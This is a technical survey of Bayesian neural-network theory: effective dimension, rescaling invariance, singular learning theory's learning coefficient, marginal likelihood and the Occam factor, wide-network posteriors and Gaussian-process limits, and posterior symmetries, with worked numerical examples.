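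Effective dimension's correlation of 0.94 is impressive for a measure computed without test data, but the logarithm of the path-norm did equally well, and it has nothing to do with curvature or posteriors. In a second comparison, on convolutional networks of varying width and depth, the log path-norm correlated with test loss at 0.98 and effective dimension at 0.93. Maddox and colleagues reply that the path-norm is sensitive to experimental details and doesn't explain why a model should generalize. That criticism is fair, but the correlations still don't establish that the wider networks predict better because their effective dimension is low.

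They also report a matching peak in linear regression, with 200 observations and a growing number of mostly irrelevant features. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula. For independent features of variance one, the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX grow roughly in proportion to D beyond the threshold. At α = 1 the effective dimension should therefore rise, from about 186 at 200 features to nearly 200 at 2,000, while the variance of the predictions falls. Adding weights doesn't necessarily lower the effective dimension, though it did fall in the ResNet18s.

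Another of their experiments tested the directions that effective dimension leaves out. They trained a small classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points arranged in two spirals. Moving the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the 500 flattest directions left the label of every point unchanged. A step of 0.1 in the three steepest directions visibly moved the boundary between the classes. They conclude that the flat directions contain no further information about the function. This can't be true in general, because moving along the free direction of the quadratic changes the prediction at x = 2 without limit. The spiral experiment tested predictions only in the region the training data covered, where 1,000 points in two dimensions leave few gaps.

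### Rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection to curvature-based measures in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Multiplying one layer's weights by a factor a and dividing the next layer's by a leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged but changes the Hessian. Second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights shrink by a factor of a², and those with respect to the next layer's weights grow by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues proved that, at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some rescaling makes the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

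The single unit w₁·ReLU(w₂x) shows the effect on effective dimension. Let there be one training input, x = 0.1, with unit noise and α = 1. All of the following weights compute 6x for positive x:

| w₁ | w₂ | Nonzero eigenvalue | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 36 | 0.97 |

So the number of directions the data seem to determine is close to zero or close to one, depending on which parameter setting training finds, even though these settings all compute the same function.

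Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only models with the same parameterization, but this doesn't fully solve it, since all four rows share one parameterization. Weight decay helps more. The first row has the smallest sum of squares, so it is the MAP estimate among these copies, and a network trained to its MAP estimate has a definite effective dimension. The problem arises because the prior, a Gaussian with a single variance, stays fixed while the weights are rescaled. Rescaling the prior with the weights would also solve it, because effective dimension compares the curvature of the likelihood with that of the prior, and a linear change of coordinates applied to both leaves the sum unchanged.

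Others have tried to build the invariance into the measure. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that its measure of flatness doesn't change when a layer or a single unit is rescaled. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still calls the general problem unsolved, because rescaling unit by unit can change many of these measures.

### When the valley is not quadratic

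Curvature can also fail at a fixed weight setting. Consider a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x, w) = w₁w₂x, and suppose the true output is always zero. If the inputs have mean square one, the expected squared error is

L(w) = w₁²w₂².

The error L = w₁²w₂² is zero wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so the best weights form two lines that cross at the origin. The second derivatives of L are 2w₂², 2w₁² and 4w₁w₂, which are all zero at the origin. A quadratic expansion there is therefore zero in every direction, but the actual error at (t, t) is t⁴, which reaches 1 at t = 1. The effective dimension at the origin is zero for any α, and a Gaussian fitted to the curvature alone would be infinitely wide.

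Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such cases. A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the expected curvature is positive in every direction at every weight setting. All other models are singular, and that includes most neural networks. In place of curvature, the theory measures the volume V(ε) of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, for small ε this volume always has the form

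V(ε) ≈ c·ε^Λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient (most papers write λ) and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The larger Λ is, the faster good weights become rare as the tolerance shrinks. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance adds Λ bits to the number needed to specify the weights.

We can work out both numbers for L = w₁²w₂² by measuring an area. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region with L < ε has area 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so Λ = ½ and m = 2. For a regular model with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so Λ = 1 and m = 1.

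| Tolerance ε | Share of the square with w₁² + w₂² < ε | Share of the square with w₁²w₂² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

*Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) gives a general method for finding Λ and m. A theorem of algebraic geometry guarantees new coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of even powers, ξ₁^(2k₁)·ξ₂^(2k₂)⋯. The prior, multiplied by the factor for the change of volume, becomes ξ₁^(h₁)·ξ₂^(h₂)⋯ times a positive function. Then Λ is the smallest value of (h+1)/(2k), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss w₁²w₂² already has this form, with k = 1 and h = 0 for both weights, so Λ = ½ and m = 2. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = ξ₁, w₂ = ξ₁ξ₂ turns the loss into ξ₁²(1 + ξ₂²) with volume factor |ξ₁|, so k = 1, h = 1 and Λ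 = 1. Lau and colleagues give w₁²w₂⁴ as an example with a still lower coefficient. Its two weights give ½ and ¼, so Λ = ¼.

The learning coefficient matters to a Bayesian because it governs the evidence, p(data), which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. With N examples, the average is dominated by weights whose loss is within about 1/N of the minimum. The evidence is therefore roughly the best likelihood times V(1/N), and taking logarithms gives Watanabe's formula:

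log p(data) = log p(data | w₀) − Λ·log N + (m−1)·log log N + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ is a best weight setting. In a regular model Λ = D/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that charges ½ log N for each weight. At N = 10,000, the regular two-weight model pays 9.2 for its flexibility. The singular one pays 4.6 and gets 2.2 back from its multiplicity, for a net 2.4.

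For this reason, statisticians treat 2Λ as an effective number of parameters. Wei and Lau cite Watanabe's result that the exact Bayesian predictive distribution has an expected divergence from the truth of about Λ/N. So the singular model above has half the expected divergence of the regular one. For a maximum-likelihood or MAP estimate, the constant in place of Λ can be much larger.

### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

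Researchers know the exact learning coefficient for only a few kinds of network and have to estimate it for the rest. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) derives values for deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no activation between them, and for three-layer ReLU networks.

Lau and colleagues defined a local version, which restricts the volume to a small ball around trained weights w*. They proved that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave this version unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU unit therefore doesn't change the exponent in the volume formula, though it can change the constant c and the effective dimension.

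Their estimator draws weights near w* from a flattened posterior, in which they divide the log-likelihood by log N and add a Gaussian pull towards w*. The estimate is

(N / log N) × (average training loss of the sampled weights − training loss at w*).

In a quadratic valley with D directions, each direction adds (log N)/(2N) to the average loss, so the estimate is D/2, the correct value. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at every step.

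When ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch size or more momentum each lowered the coefficient estimated during training and raised test accuracy. Most of these networks had a training loss close to zero, so the loss could not be used to distinguish them.

The reliability of such estimates depends on the sampler. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the true coefficient can be computed. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that no existing theorem guarantees convergence for these networks. The loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial of degree four or more, and its gradient can grow so steeply far from the minimum that a step of fixed size overshoots further each time.

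Plain SGLD estimated the coefficient accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant share of the runs broke down numerically. SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts the step size to each weight, performed best because it was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks correctly more often, although it overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions. On a small language model whose true coefficient is unknown, plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong values without any warning sign, while the RMSProp version failed visibly.

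These tests support using the estimates to compare networks more than they support treating them as exact counts. Researchers have checked the samplers at this scale only on deep linear networks, which can represent only linear functions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes another limitation, that SGLD-based estimators need many passes through the data to settle, and proposes estimating the local volume directly from a few samples.

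A property of the posterior also may not carry over to a network trained by gradient descent. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, where the learning coefficient determines how much room the weights have to move. Under the paper's assumptions, which include large batches, the weights settle locally into a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to some power. That power depends on how easily gradient descent can reach each region, so a trained network need not be a typical draw from the posterior itself.

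### The Occam factor

The evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, is widely used to choose between models, such as different architectures or priors. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, explain its built-in preference for simplicity with an approximation:

p(data) ≈ (likelihood at the best weights) × (width of the posterior / width of the prior).

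The second ratio is the Occam factor, after Occam's razor. It is small when the data rule out most of what the prior allowed.

In the Gaussian case, a direction with eigenvalue λ contributes a factor of √(α/(λ+α)), and a further factor of exp(−α‖w‖²/2) penalizes large weights at the MAP estimate. At α = 1, the 1,000-weight model has direction factors of 0.032, 0.30 and 0.95, and the other 997 are exactly one, so the free directions again add no penalty. The product of all 1,000 is about 0.009. The Bayesian information criterion would penalize every weight, and with 10,000 observations its factor would be e^(−4605).

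Once the data determine a direction well, determining it more precisely barely changes the effective dimension but still shrinks the Occam factor. Raising an eigenvalue from 10 to 1000 adds only 0.09 to the effective dimension, because the direction already counted as nearly determined. The same change divides the Occam factor by 9.5, because less of the prior probability lies in the narrower range that the data allow.

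More weights can raise the marginal likelihood as well as lower it. Compare a straight line, w₂x + w₃, with the full quadratic. Give each weight a standard Gaussian prior and let the noise have standard deviation 0.1. Both models can fit two points exactly, and these are their marginal likelihoods:

| Training data | Line | Quadratic | Quadratic with prior standard deviation 1,000 on w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
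| (0,0) and (1,1) | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.00016 |
| (0,0) and (1,3) | 0.0019 | 0.012 | 0.00016 |

For the first dataset, the line is slightly more probable. For the second, a slope of 3 is unlikely under the line's prior, and the quadratic, which can share the rise between two weights, is six times more probable. In the last column, the prior on w₁ is so wide that it gives little probability to any particular dataset, and the line is more probable for both datasets. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which very diffuse priors lead to choosing the simplest model whatever the data are (Mattei, 2019, *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*). The paradox matters in practice because diffuse priors look neutral and are therefore a popular default.

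### When the marginal likelihood picks the worse model

The marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would generate the training data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this differs from what people choosing a trained model usually want to know, which is how well the posterior will predict new data.

The gap is easiest to see by splitting the marginal likelihood into a sequence of predictions:

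log p(data) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The first terms measure how well the model predicts after seeing almost no data, and they count as much as the last terms, which measure how well it predicts after seeing nearly all of it. A flexible model with a vague prior can predict so badly at first that its total is lower than another model's, even if it learns quickly and ends up predicting better.

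One example uses sums of sines and cosines to compare a three-frequency model with a nine-frequency model on 100 noisy points from a function with nine frequencies. Both models had a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model. It predicted better after about 50 points, but its log marginal likelihood, which also counts the earlier predictions, stayed lower until there were 297 points. When the nine-frequency model was given a prior that shrinks the coefficients at higher frequencies, matching the pattern in the true coefficients, it predicted well at both small and large sample sizes. The vague prior, rather than the number of coefficients, had caused its poor early predictions.

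Lotfi and colleagues propose a remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms. When they scored only the points after the first 85, the nine-frequency model won by 28.9 to 11.5. The measure resembles testing on held-out data, and they concede that tuning a model to maximize it can still overfit the held-out points.

They found the same problem in 25 convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They estimated each network's marginal likelihood with a Laplace approximation and compared the resulting ranking with test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was positive at a prior precision of 100 and became increasingly negative at 0.1 and 0.001, although changing the precision had little effect on accuracy. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy throughout, but the largest convolutional networks, which were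 overconfident, did not follow this trend.

Two problems affect the network result. Prior and posterior performance differ, which would remain a problem even if we could compute the marginal likelihood exactly. The Laplace approximation also depends on the number of weights and covers only one peak of a posterior that may have many. Lotfi and colleagues isolate the approximation problem in a model with a single weight w that predicts sin(w). Widening a uniform prior on w brings in more equally good peaks, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it counts only one peak and divides by the prior's width. Tuning the prior precision separately for each layer restored a positive correlation in their networks, but they offer no rule for how many precisions to tune.

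### Finite data and unlimited data

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls the learning coefficient "the correct way to count the effective number of parameters" in a deep network. Whether this is correct depends on the amount of data. The theory fixes the network and lets the number of training examples, N, grow without limit, so it describes what the whole input distribution would determine rather than what a given training set has determined.

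For the quadratic, if inputs can fall anywhere, enough data will determine all three weights, so Λ = 3/2 and the effective number of parameters, 2Λ, is 3. Two training points give an effective dimension of at most 2, because they leave c free to change. The effective dimension is also lower than 2Λ for the loss w₁²w₂² at the origin, where it is 0 and 2Λ is 1, but for a different reason. The data do constrain the weights there, but the effective dimension doesn't reflect this because the curvature at the origin is zero.

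| Measure | Main assumptions | Effect of rescaling a ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | The loss is close to quadratic around one weight setting, and α is a sensible scale for every weight | Changes it |
| Learning coefficient | N is large enough for the limiting formula to hold | None |
| Marginal likelihood | The prior is a fair description of what we expected before seeing any data | None if exact, but the Laplace estimate changes |

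The assumption about N is the hardest to accept for an overparameterized network. The 1,741-weight tanh network with four training points has an effective dimension of at most 4, and a formula for unlimited data adds little. Lau and colleagues studied ResNet18s, which are less extreme but also have far more weights than the 500,000 outputs in CIFAR-10. Their estimates describe how quickly the training loss rises around a solution at one sample size. These estimates are useful for comparing solutions, but they are not the limit in Watanabe's theorem, and they don't measure how far a prediction can move along the directions in which the training loss doesn't rise.

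## What does the exact posterior look like when weights are redundant?

How far a prediction can move along the free directions depends on how the posterior spreads its probability there. We can derive this spread exactly for a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Similar formulas describe a neural network as its width goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed.

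### The covariance splits in two

As before, the rows of X are the training inputs, y holds the training outputs, the noise has variance σ² and every weight has a prior variance of 1/α. Minus the log-posterior is again a squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and in a linear model both terms are quadratic in w. The posterior is therefore Gaussian. The inverse of its covariance S is the matrix of second derivatives of that sum, and its mean μ is the point where the gradient is zero:

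S = (XᵀX/σ² + αI)⁻¹, μ = S·Xᵀy/σ².

Here I is the identity matrix and XᵀX/σ² is the GGN matrix. A direction with eigenvalue λ has posterior variance 1/(λ+α), as in the effective dimension, so we can write S as a sum over the determined directions vᵢ, each of length 1, plus a single term for all the free directions:

S = Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ/(λᵢ+α) + P/α,

where P projects onto the free directions. The data shrink the variance in the first part. In the second part it is still 1/α, exactly as in the prior. The posterior mean has no free component at all, because it equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ + ασ²I)⁻¹y, which is a combination of the training inputs.

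### Two weights and one observation

Suppose y = w₁ + w₂ plus noise of variance 0.01. Both weights have a prior variance of 1, and we observe y = 2. The GGN matrix has eigenvalue 200 along (1, 1) and zero along (1, −1). The posterior variance is therefore 1/201 (about 0.005) along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The posterior mean is (0.995, 0.995).

The prediction at a new input x has mean x·μ and variance xᵀSx, leaving out the noise in any new measurement:

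| New input | Mean | Variance before the observation | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.99 | 2 | 0.01 |
| (2, 2) | 3.98 | 8 | 0.04 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The input (1, −1) is perpendicular to the training input, so the observation carries no information about the output there.

The variances of the individual weights show little of this, since each has only halved, to 0.50. The observation has mainly fixed the relation between the weights. Their correlation is now −0.99, so if w₁ is high, w₂ must be low.

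The clean split depends on the equal prior variances. With a prior variance of 0.01 on w₁ and 1 on w₂, the same observation cuts the variance along (1, −1) from 0.505 to 0.025. The prior keeps w₁ close to zero, so w₂ must be close to 2, and the observation constrains the difference between the weights as well as their sum. For any prior, the data don't change the distribution of the free component *given* the determined one. With equal Gaussian variances the two components are independent, so the free component keeps its prior distribution. If the prior makes them dependent, data about the determined component also inform the free one.

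### Taking the noise to zero

As the noise variance goes to zero, every λᵢ grows without limit and the variance along the determined directions shrinks to zero. With the equal-variance prior, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to the weights that fit every example exactly, and its centre is the minimum-norm solution. In the two-weight model, the weights that fit exactly form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the posterior becomes a Gaussian of variance 1 along that line, centred on (1, 1).

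For the quadratic through (0,0) and (1,1), a prior variance of 1 gives c a posterior mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 0.71. The prediction at x = 2 then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, split each new input in the same way, into a part x_∥ that is a combination of training inputs and a perpendicular remainder x_⊥. If w* is the minimum-norm solution and w_⊥ is the free component of the weights, then

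f(x) = w*·x_∥ + w_⊥·x_⊥.

Only the second term is random, and its variance is ‖x_⊥‖²/α. With isotropic features and ten weights per observation, x_⊥ contains on average nine tenths of a new input's squared length, so the posterior keeps about 90% of the prior variance. These wide error bars are reasonable because the minimum-norm solution predicts only slightly better than always guessing zero. But a single draw of the weights adds a random error of the same size, which can make predictions much worse when new inputs differ systematically from the training data.

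We can draw an exact sample from the zero-noise posterior by drawing starting weights from the prior and running gradient descent until the model fits. This works because gradient descent never changes the free component of the weights. From (0.3, −0.9), for example, training adds 1.3 to both weights and ends at (1.6, 0.4), which fits the observation and keeps the initial difference of 1.2. Hron, Novak and colleagues (*Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, 2022) credit Matthews and colleagues with proving the equivalent result in 2017 for a neural network in which only the last layer is trained. That layer is a linear model whose features are the outputs of the last hidden layer.

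### Wide networks become Gaussian processes

A full network is not linear in its weights, but its behavior simplifies as its hidden layers widen. In 1996 Radford Neal considered a network with one hidden layer and independent output weights whose prior variance is inversely proportional to the width. The output at any input is then a sum of many small, independent contributions, so it becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which defines a Gaussian process. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma et al., 2022) notes that Neal's proof required a bounded activation. Lee et al. and Matthews et al. later extended the result to deeper networks and to activations such as ReLU.

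A Gaussian process with mean zero is specified by its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. In a wide network without an output bias, the kernel is proportional to the average, over the units of the last hidden layer, of the product of a unit's values at x and x′. Write K for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k_x for the vector of kernel values between x and each training input. With Gaussian noise, the posterior at x has

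mean k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

variance k(x, x) − k_xᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_x.

The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data. The two-weight model has the kernel x·x′, and the formula gives 8 − 4²/2.01 = 0.04 at (2, 2), as before. At (1, −1), the kernel value with the training input is zero, so the variance stays at its prior value of 2. The weights don't appear in these formulas, and the matrix to invert has one row per training example, however many weights the network has.

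Neal and those who extended his result proved that the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as the network's width grows. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior over functions also converges, to the posterior of that Gaussian process. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood, which depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training inputs. If the likelihood is a bounded and continuous function of those outputs, averages under the reweighted prior converge whenever averages under the prior do. The theorem also covers classification, where the limiting posterior is not Gaussian.

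They checked this by rejection sampling, which is slow but exact. They drew all the weights from the prior and kept each draw with a probability equal to its likelihood, scaled to be at most one. The test used a small dataset, networks with three hidden layers, and noise of variance 0.01. Of two million draws at each width, they kept 3,187 at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000. The posterior mean and variance approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew.

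Both differed clearly from the predictions for very wide networks with all layers trained by gradient descent, which follow the neural tangent kernel instead. So drawing weights from the prior and then training them gives exact posterior draws for the last layer alone, but not for the whole network.

### Each weight returns to its prior

In the same paper, Hron and colleagues proved that as the network widens, the posterior of any fixed, finite set of weights, excluding the output bias, converges to its prior. This seems to contradict the previous result, because it is unclear how the function can fit the data if we learn nothing from the data about any particular weight.

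Stretching the two-weight example to n weights shows how. Let y = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/√n plus noise of variance 0.01, with a prior variance of 1 for every weight, and observe y = 2 again:

| Number of weights | Mean of each weight | Variance of each weight | Correlation between two weights | Output mean | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.505 | −0.98 | 1.98 | 0.0099 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 0.990 | −0.01 | 1.98 | 0.0099 |
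| 10,000 | 0.0198 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.0099 |

With 10,000 weights, shifting each by 0.02 in the same direction moves the output by 2. Similarly, correlations of only −0.0001 across about 50 million pairs of weights together reduce the variance of the output from 1 to 0.0099. The single determined direction is as well determined as ever, but it has a very small component along each weight.

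Whether the posterior as a whole approaches the prior depends on the measure of distance. Hron and colleagues found that, in a linear regression like this one, the Wasserstein distance (the typical distance the weights must move to turn one distribution into the other) shrinks as 1/√n if the factor 1/√n is part of the weights. If the factor is outside the weights, as in the table, it doesn't shrink. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from posterior to prior, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between their densities, doesn't depend on this choice and is about 3.8 for every n in the table.

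Hron and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for networks with Gaussian noise, the divergence between the prior and the posterior over all the weights converges to a positive constant. This constant equals the divergence between the prior and posterior of the Gaussian process, so the weights together retain everything learned about the function.

For any fixed hidden layers, the last layer is a Bayesian linear regression, and the formulas for S and μ apply to it exactly. The posterior of the hidden layers is proportional to their prior multiplied by the marginal likelihood of that regression, which depends on them only through the kernel they produce. As the width grows, the kernel settles to the same value for almost every draw of the hidden layers. The marginal likelihood then becomes constant, so the hidden layers keep their prior and the data inform only the last layer. Subtracting μ from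 the last-layer weights and rescaling them by S^(−1/2) turns their posterior, given the hidden layers, into a standard Gaussian. The main theorem is that the divergence between the prior and the posterior of all the transformed weights goes to zero as the width grows.

An infinitely wide Bayesian network is a random-feature model, much like the one in which Belkin and colleagues first saw double descent. We can sample from its posterior by drawing the hidden layers from the prior and solving a linear regression for the last layer.

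For finite widths, Hron and colleagues ran a Markov chain sampler on the transformed weights, which gave up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples per step. The gain was about tenfold for a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10. For a residual network, the gain reached that level only when the last hidden layer had at least about as many units as there were observations. *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024) develops other samplers from the same theorem.

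### When the free directions learn from the data

A kernel fixed in advance is a serious limitation because the network's hidden features then don't depend on the data, as Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) point out in *Beyond NNGP*. Trained networks are valued largely for learning useful features. These theorems also take the width to infinity while the dataset stays the same size. If the depth or the dataset also grows, the free directions can stop behaving like the prior.

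The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with a standard Gaussian prior on all three weights. It computes the same functions as the two-weight model, with effective weights aw₁ and aw₂. These are uncorrelated under the prior but not independent, because both are large when a is large. Suppose we observe the sum of the effective weights without noise. A large sum suggests a large a, and therefore a large spread in the difference:

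| Observed output at (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1), two-weight model | Variance along (1, −1), with the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.6 |

The prior variance is 1 in both models. The observation still gives no information about the sign of the difference, but in the second model it does affect how large the difference is likely to be.

Hanin and Zlokapa solved this problem exactly for linear networks of any depth and width with a single output and no noise. The mean prediction is always that of the minimum-norm solution. The only thing the data can teach the network about the free component is its length. When the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of examples, the amount learned depends on a single number, the effective depth:

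ℓ = depth × number of examples / width,

where the depth is the number of hidden layers. Let q be the squared length of the minimum-norm solution divided by the squared length that the prior expects for the determined component. With the standard prior, the variance along the free directions is e^(ℓt) times its prior value, where t solves (1 + t)·e^(ℓt) = q. If the data require weights twice as long as the prior expects, q = 4 and the formula gives:

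| Effective depth ℓ | Variance along the free directions, relative to the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 3.55 |
| Infinite | 4 |

At ℓ = 0 we recover the Gaussian process, whose free directions keep their prior variance. At the other extreme, the network rescales the free component to match the one determined by the data. A shallow network gives the same posterior if we tune its prior variance to maximize the marginal likelihood, so a deep network achieves this without tuning the prior.

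Learning one overall scale is a very modest form of feature learning. In nonlinear networks, the data also change the mean prediction. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) studies activations that are nearly linear in each layer but add up to a substantial nonlinearity over many layers. When the width is much larger than both the depth and the number of examples, it again finds a fixed kernel for fairly generic data if ℓ is close to zero. When ℓ is small but not negligible, the posterior corresponds to a data-dependent kernel, for a class of data whose outputs align well with the main directions of the inputs. This kernel rescales each input's features by how well they align with the directions in which the training inputs vary most.

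*Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) derives the data-dependent kernel with a more rigorous method that covers leaky ReLU and general smooth activations. The explicit formulas are still first-order corrections for small ℓ and require fewer examples than input dimensions.

Having far more weights than outputs does not make the effective depth ℓ small. The 1,741-weight network has five hidden layers of width 20 and four examples, so ℓ = 1. A network with ten hidden layers of width 1,000 has over nine million weights, but with 50,000 examples, ℓ = 500. These values are far outside the range where the first-order formulas apply, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they give little reason to expect such networks to behave like their infinite-width limit.

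### Wide networks that do learn features

Whether the kernel stays fixed at infinite width depends on how the prior is scaled. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts the "lazy" limit, in which the kernel is fixed, with a "rich" one, in which the prior shrinks the network's outputs towards zero as the network widens. In the rich limit, the features must adapt strongly to fit targets of ordinary size.

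The n-weight example shows the difference if we replace the factor 1/√n with 1/n, which makes y the average of the weights. To produce an output near 2, the weights must now average about 2, however many there are. With a fixed noise variance, the data would lose their influence as n grows, because an average near 2 becomes extremely improbable under the prior. We can compensate by multiplying the log-likelihood by n. Every weight then has a posterior mean of 1.98 for any n, so its posterior does not return to the prior as n grows.

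Papagiannouli and colleagues analysed deep networks with this combination of smaller outputs and a stronger likelihood. With squared error, the posterior concentrates on the kernel κ that minimizes

cost(κ) + ½·yᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹y,

where the cost measures how improbable κ is under the prior and the second term measures how badly it explains the training outputs. The cost is lowest at the fixed kernel of the lazy limit, but unless every training output is zero, the best kernel is a different one.

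The rich limit is also called mean-field scaling, which is unrelated to mean-field variational inference. In the limit that *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes, the units of a layer are still independent draws from a common distribution. That distribution is the prior reweighted by a data-dependent factor, so a single unit's posterior can differ from its prior even at infinite width.

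## How do symmetries and the prior shape a real network's posterior?

Hidden units can be swapped without changing the network's function, so a real network's posterior contains many copies of every solution. If regions of very low density separate these copies, a sampler that starts near one may never reach another. Kobialka and colleagues list this fragmentation among the reasons many people consider such posteriors impractical to sample. How serious it is depends on whether the regions represent different functions and whether they are really separate.

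### Counting the copies

A layer of n units has n! orderings, and these counts multiply across layers. The 1,741-weight network, with five layers of twenty units, therefore has (20!)⁵ or about 10⁹² copies of each solution. With tanh units, whose signs can also flip, the number is about 10¹²². *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) puts the number for ResNet18 at around 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. ResNet18 adds the outputs of some layers together, and those layers must share one ordering, which leaves three independent orderings at each of its four widths (64, 128, 256 and 512). The product (64!·128!·256!·512!)³ is about 10⁵⁹³⁴, close to the paper's figure.

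The copies do not affect predictions. Laurent and colleagues show that the predictive integral over the whole weight space equals the integral over the region where each layer's units are in sorted order, multiplied by the number of orderings. A sampler that thoroughly explored only this region would therefore give exactly the right predictions.

The copies do change how individual weights look. The marginal distribution of a weight is its distribution with all the other weights averaged out. Each unit takes every position in its layer equally often, so all units in a layer have the same marginals, even if they play very different roles in any one solution. Laurent and colleagues illustrated this by training 10,000 networks with two hidden units to separate two clusters of points. A plot of one output weight against the other was symmetric about the diagonal, and sorting the units removed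 the mirror image. (These were separately trained networks, not draws from a posterior, but training doesn't distinguish between units either.)

### Modes that are not copies

Training a large network again almost always gives a new function, so the modes, or local peaks, of its posterior are not all copies of the same solution. If they were, one well-run sampler would be enough. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet18s separately on CIFAR-100 and measured how much each pair's predictions disagreed on test images. The disagreement between two copies would be close to zero, but every pair disagreed by nearly the same amount, and none were near-duplicates. By contrast, among networks with only 392 weights, trained on handwritten digits, some pairs disagreed less than half as much as expected.

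Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, simplified the prior so that they could compute the effect on predictions exactly. They restricted the inner weights of a two-layer ReLU network to 200,000 randomly drawn settings. With the inner weights fixed, the last layer is a Bayesian linear regression, so the predictive distribution is a mixture of 200,000 Gaussians, weighted by how well each setting explains the data. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the settings had a mixture weight above one in a million. With more inputs and about as many hidden units as training examples, often only one setting did.

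Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 parameter settings that explain the training data equally well but aren't related by swapping units or rescaling weights. The resulting predictions at a new input could form several separate peaks, and the spread of these predictions did not shrink when the numbers of examples, inputs and units grew in proportion. Fisher and Marzouk concede that a continuous prior might fill the gaps between the peaks. Even then, a method that explored only one peak would understate the uncertainty.

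### Paths between solutions

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found narrow paths of low training loss between separately trained networks, which is called mode connectivity. Theorists have since proved that in sufficiently wide networks without weight decay, all the weight settings with loss below a given level form one connected region. Kobialka and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Simsek and colleagues that one extra unit per layer can be enough to connect all the reordered copies.

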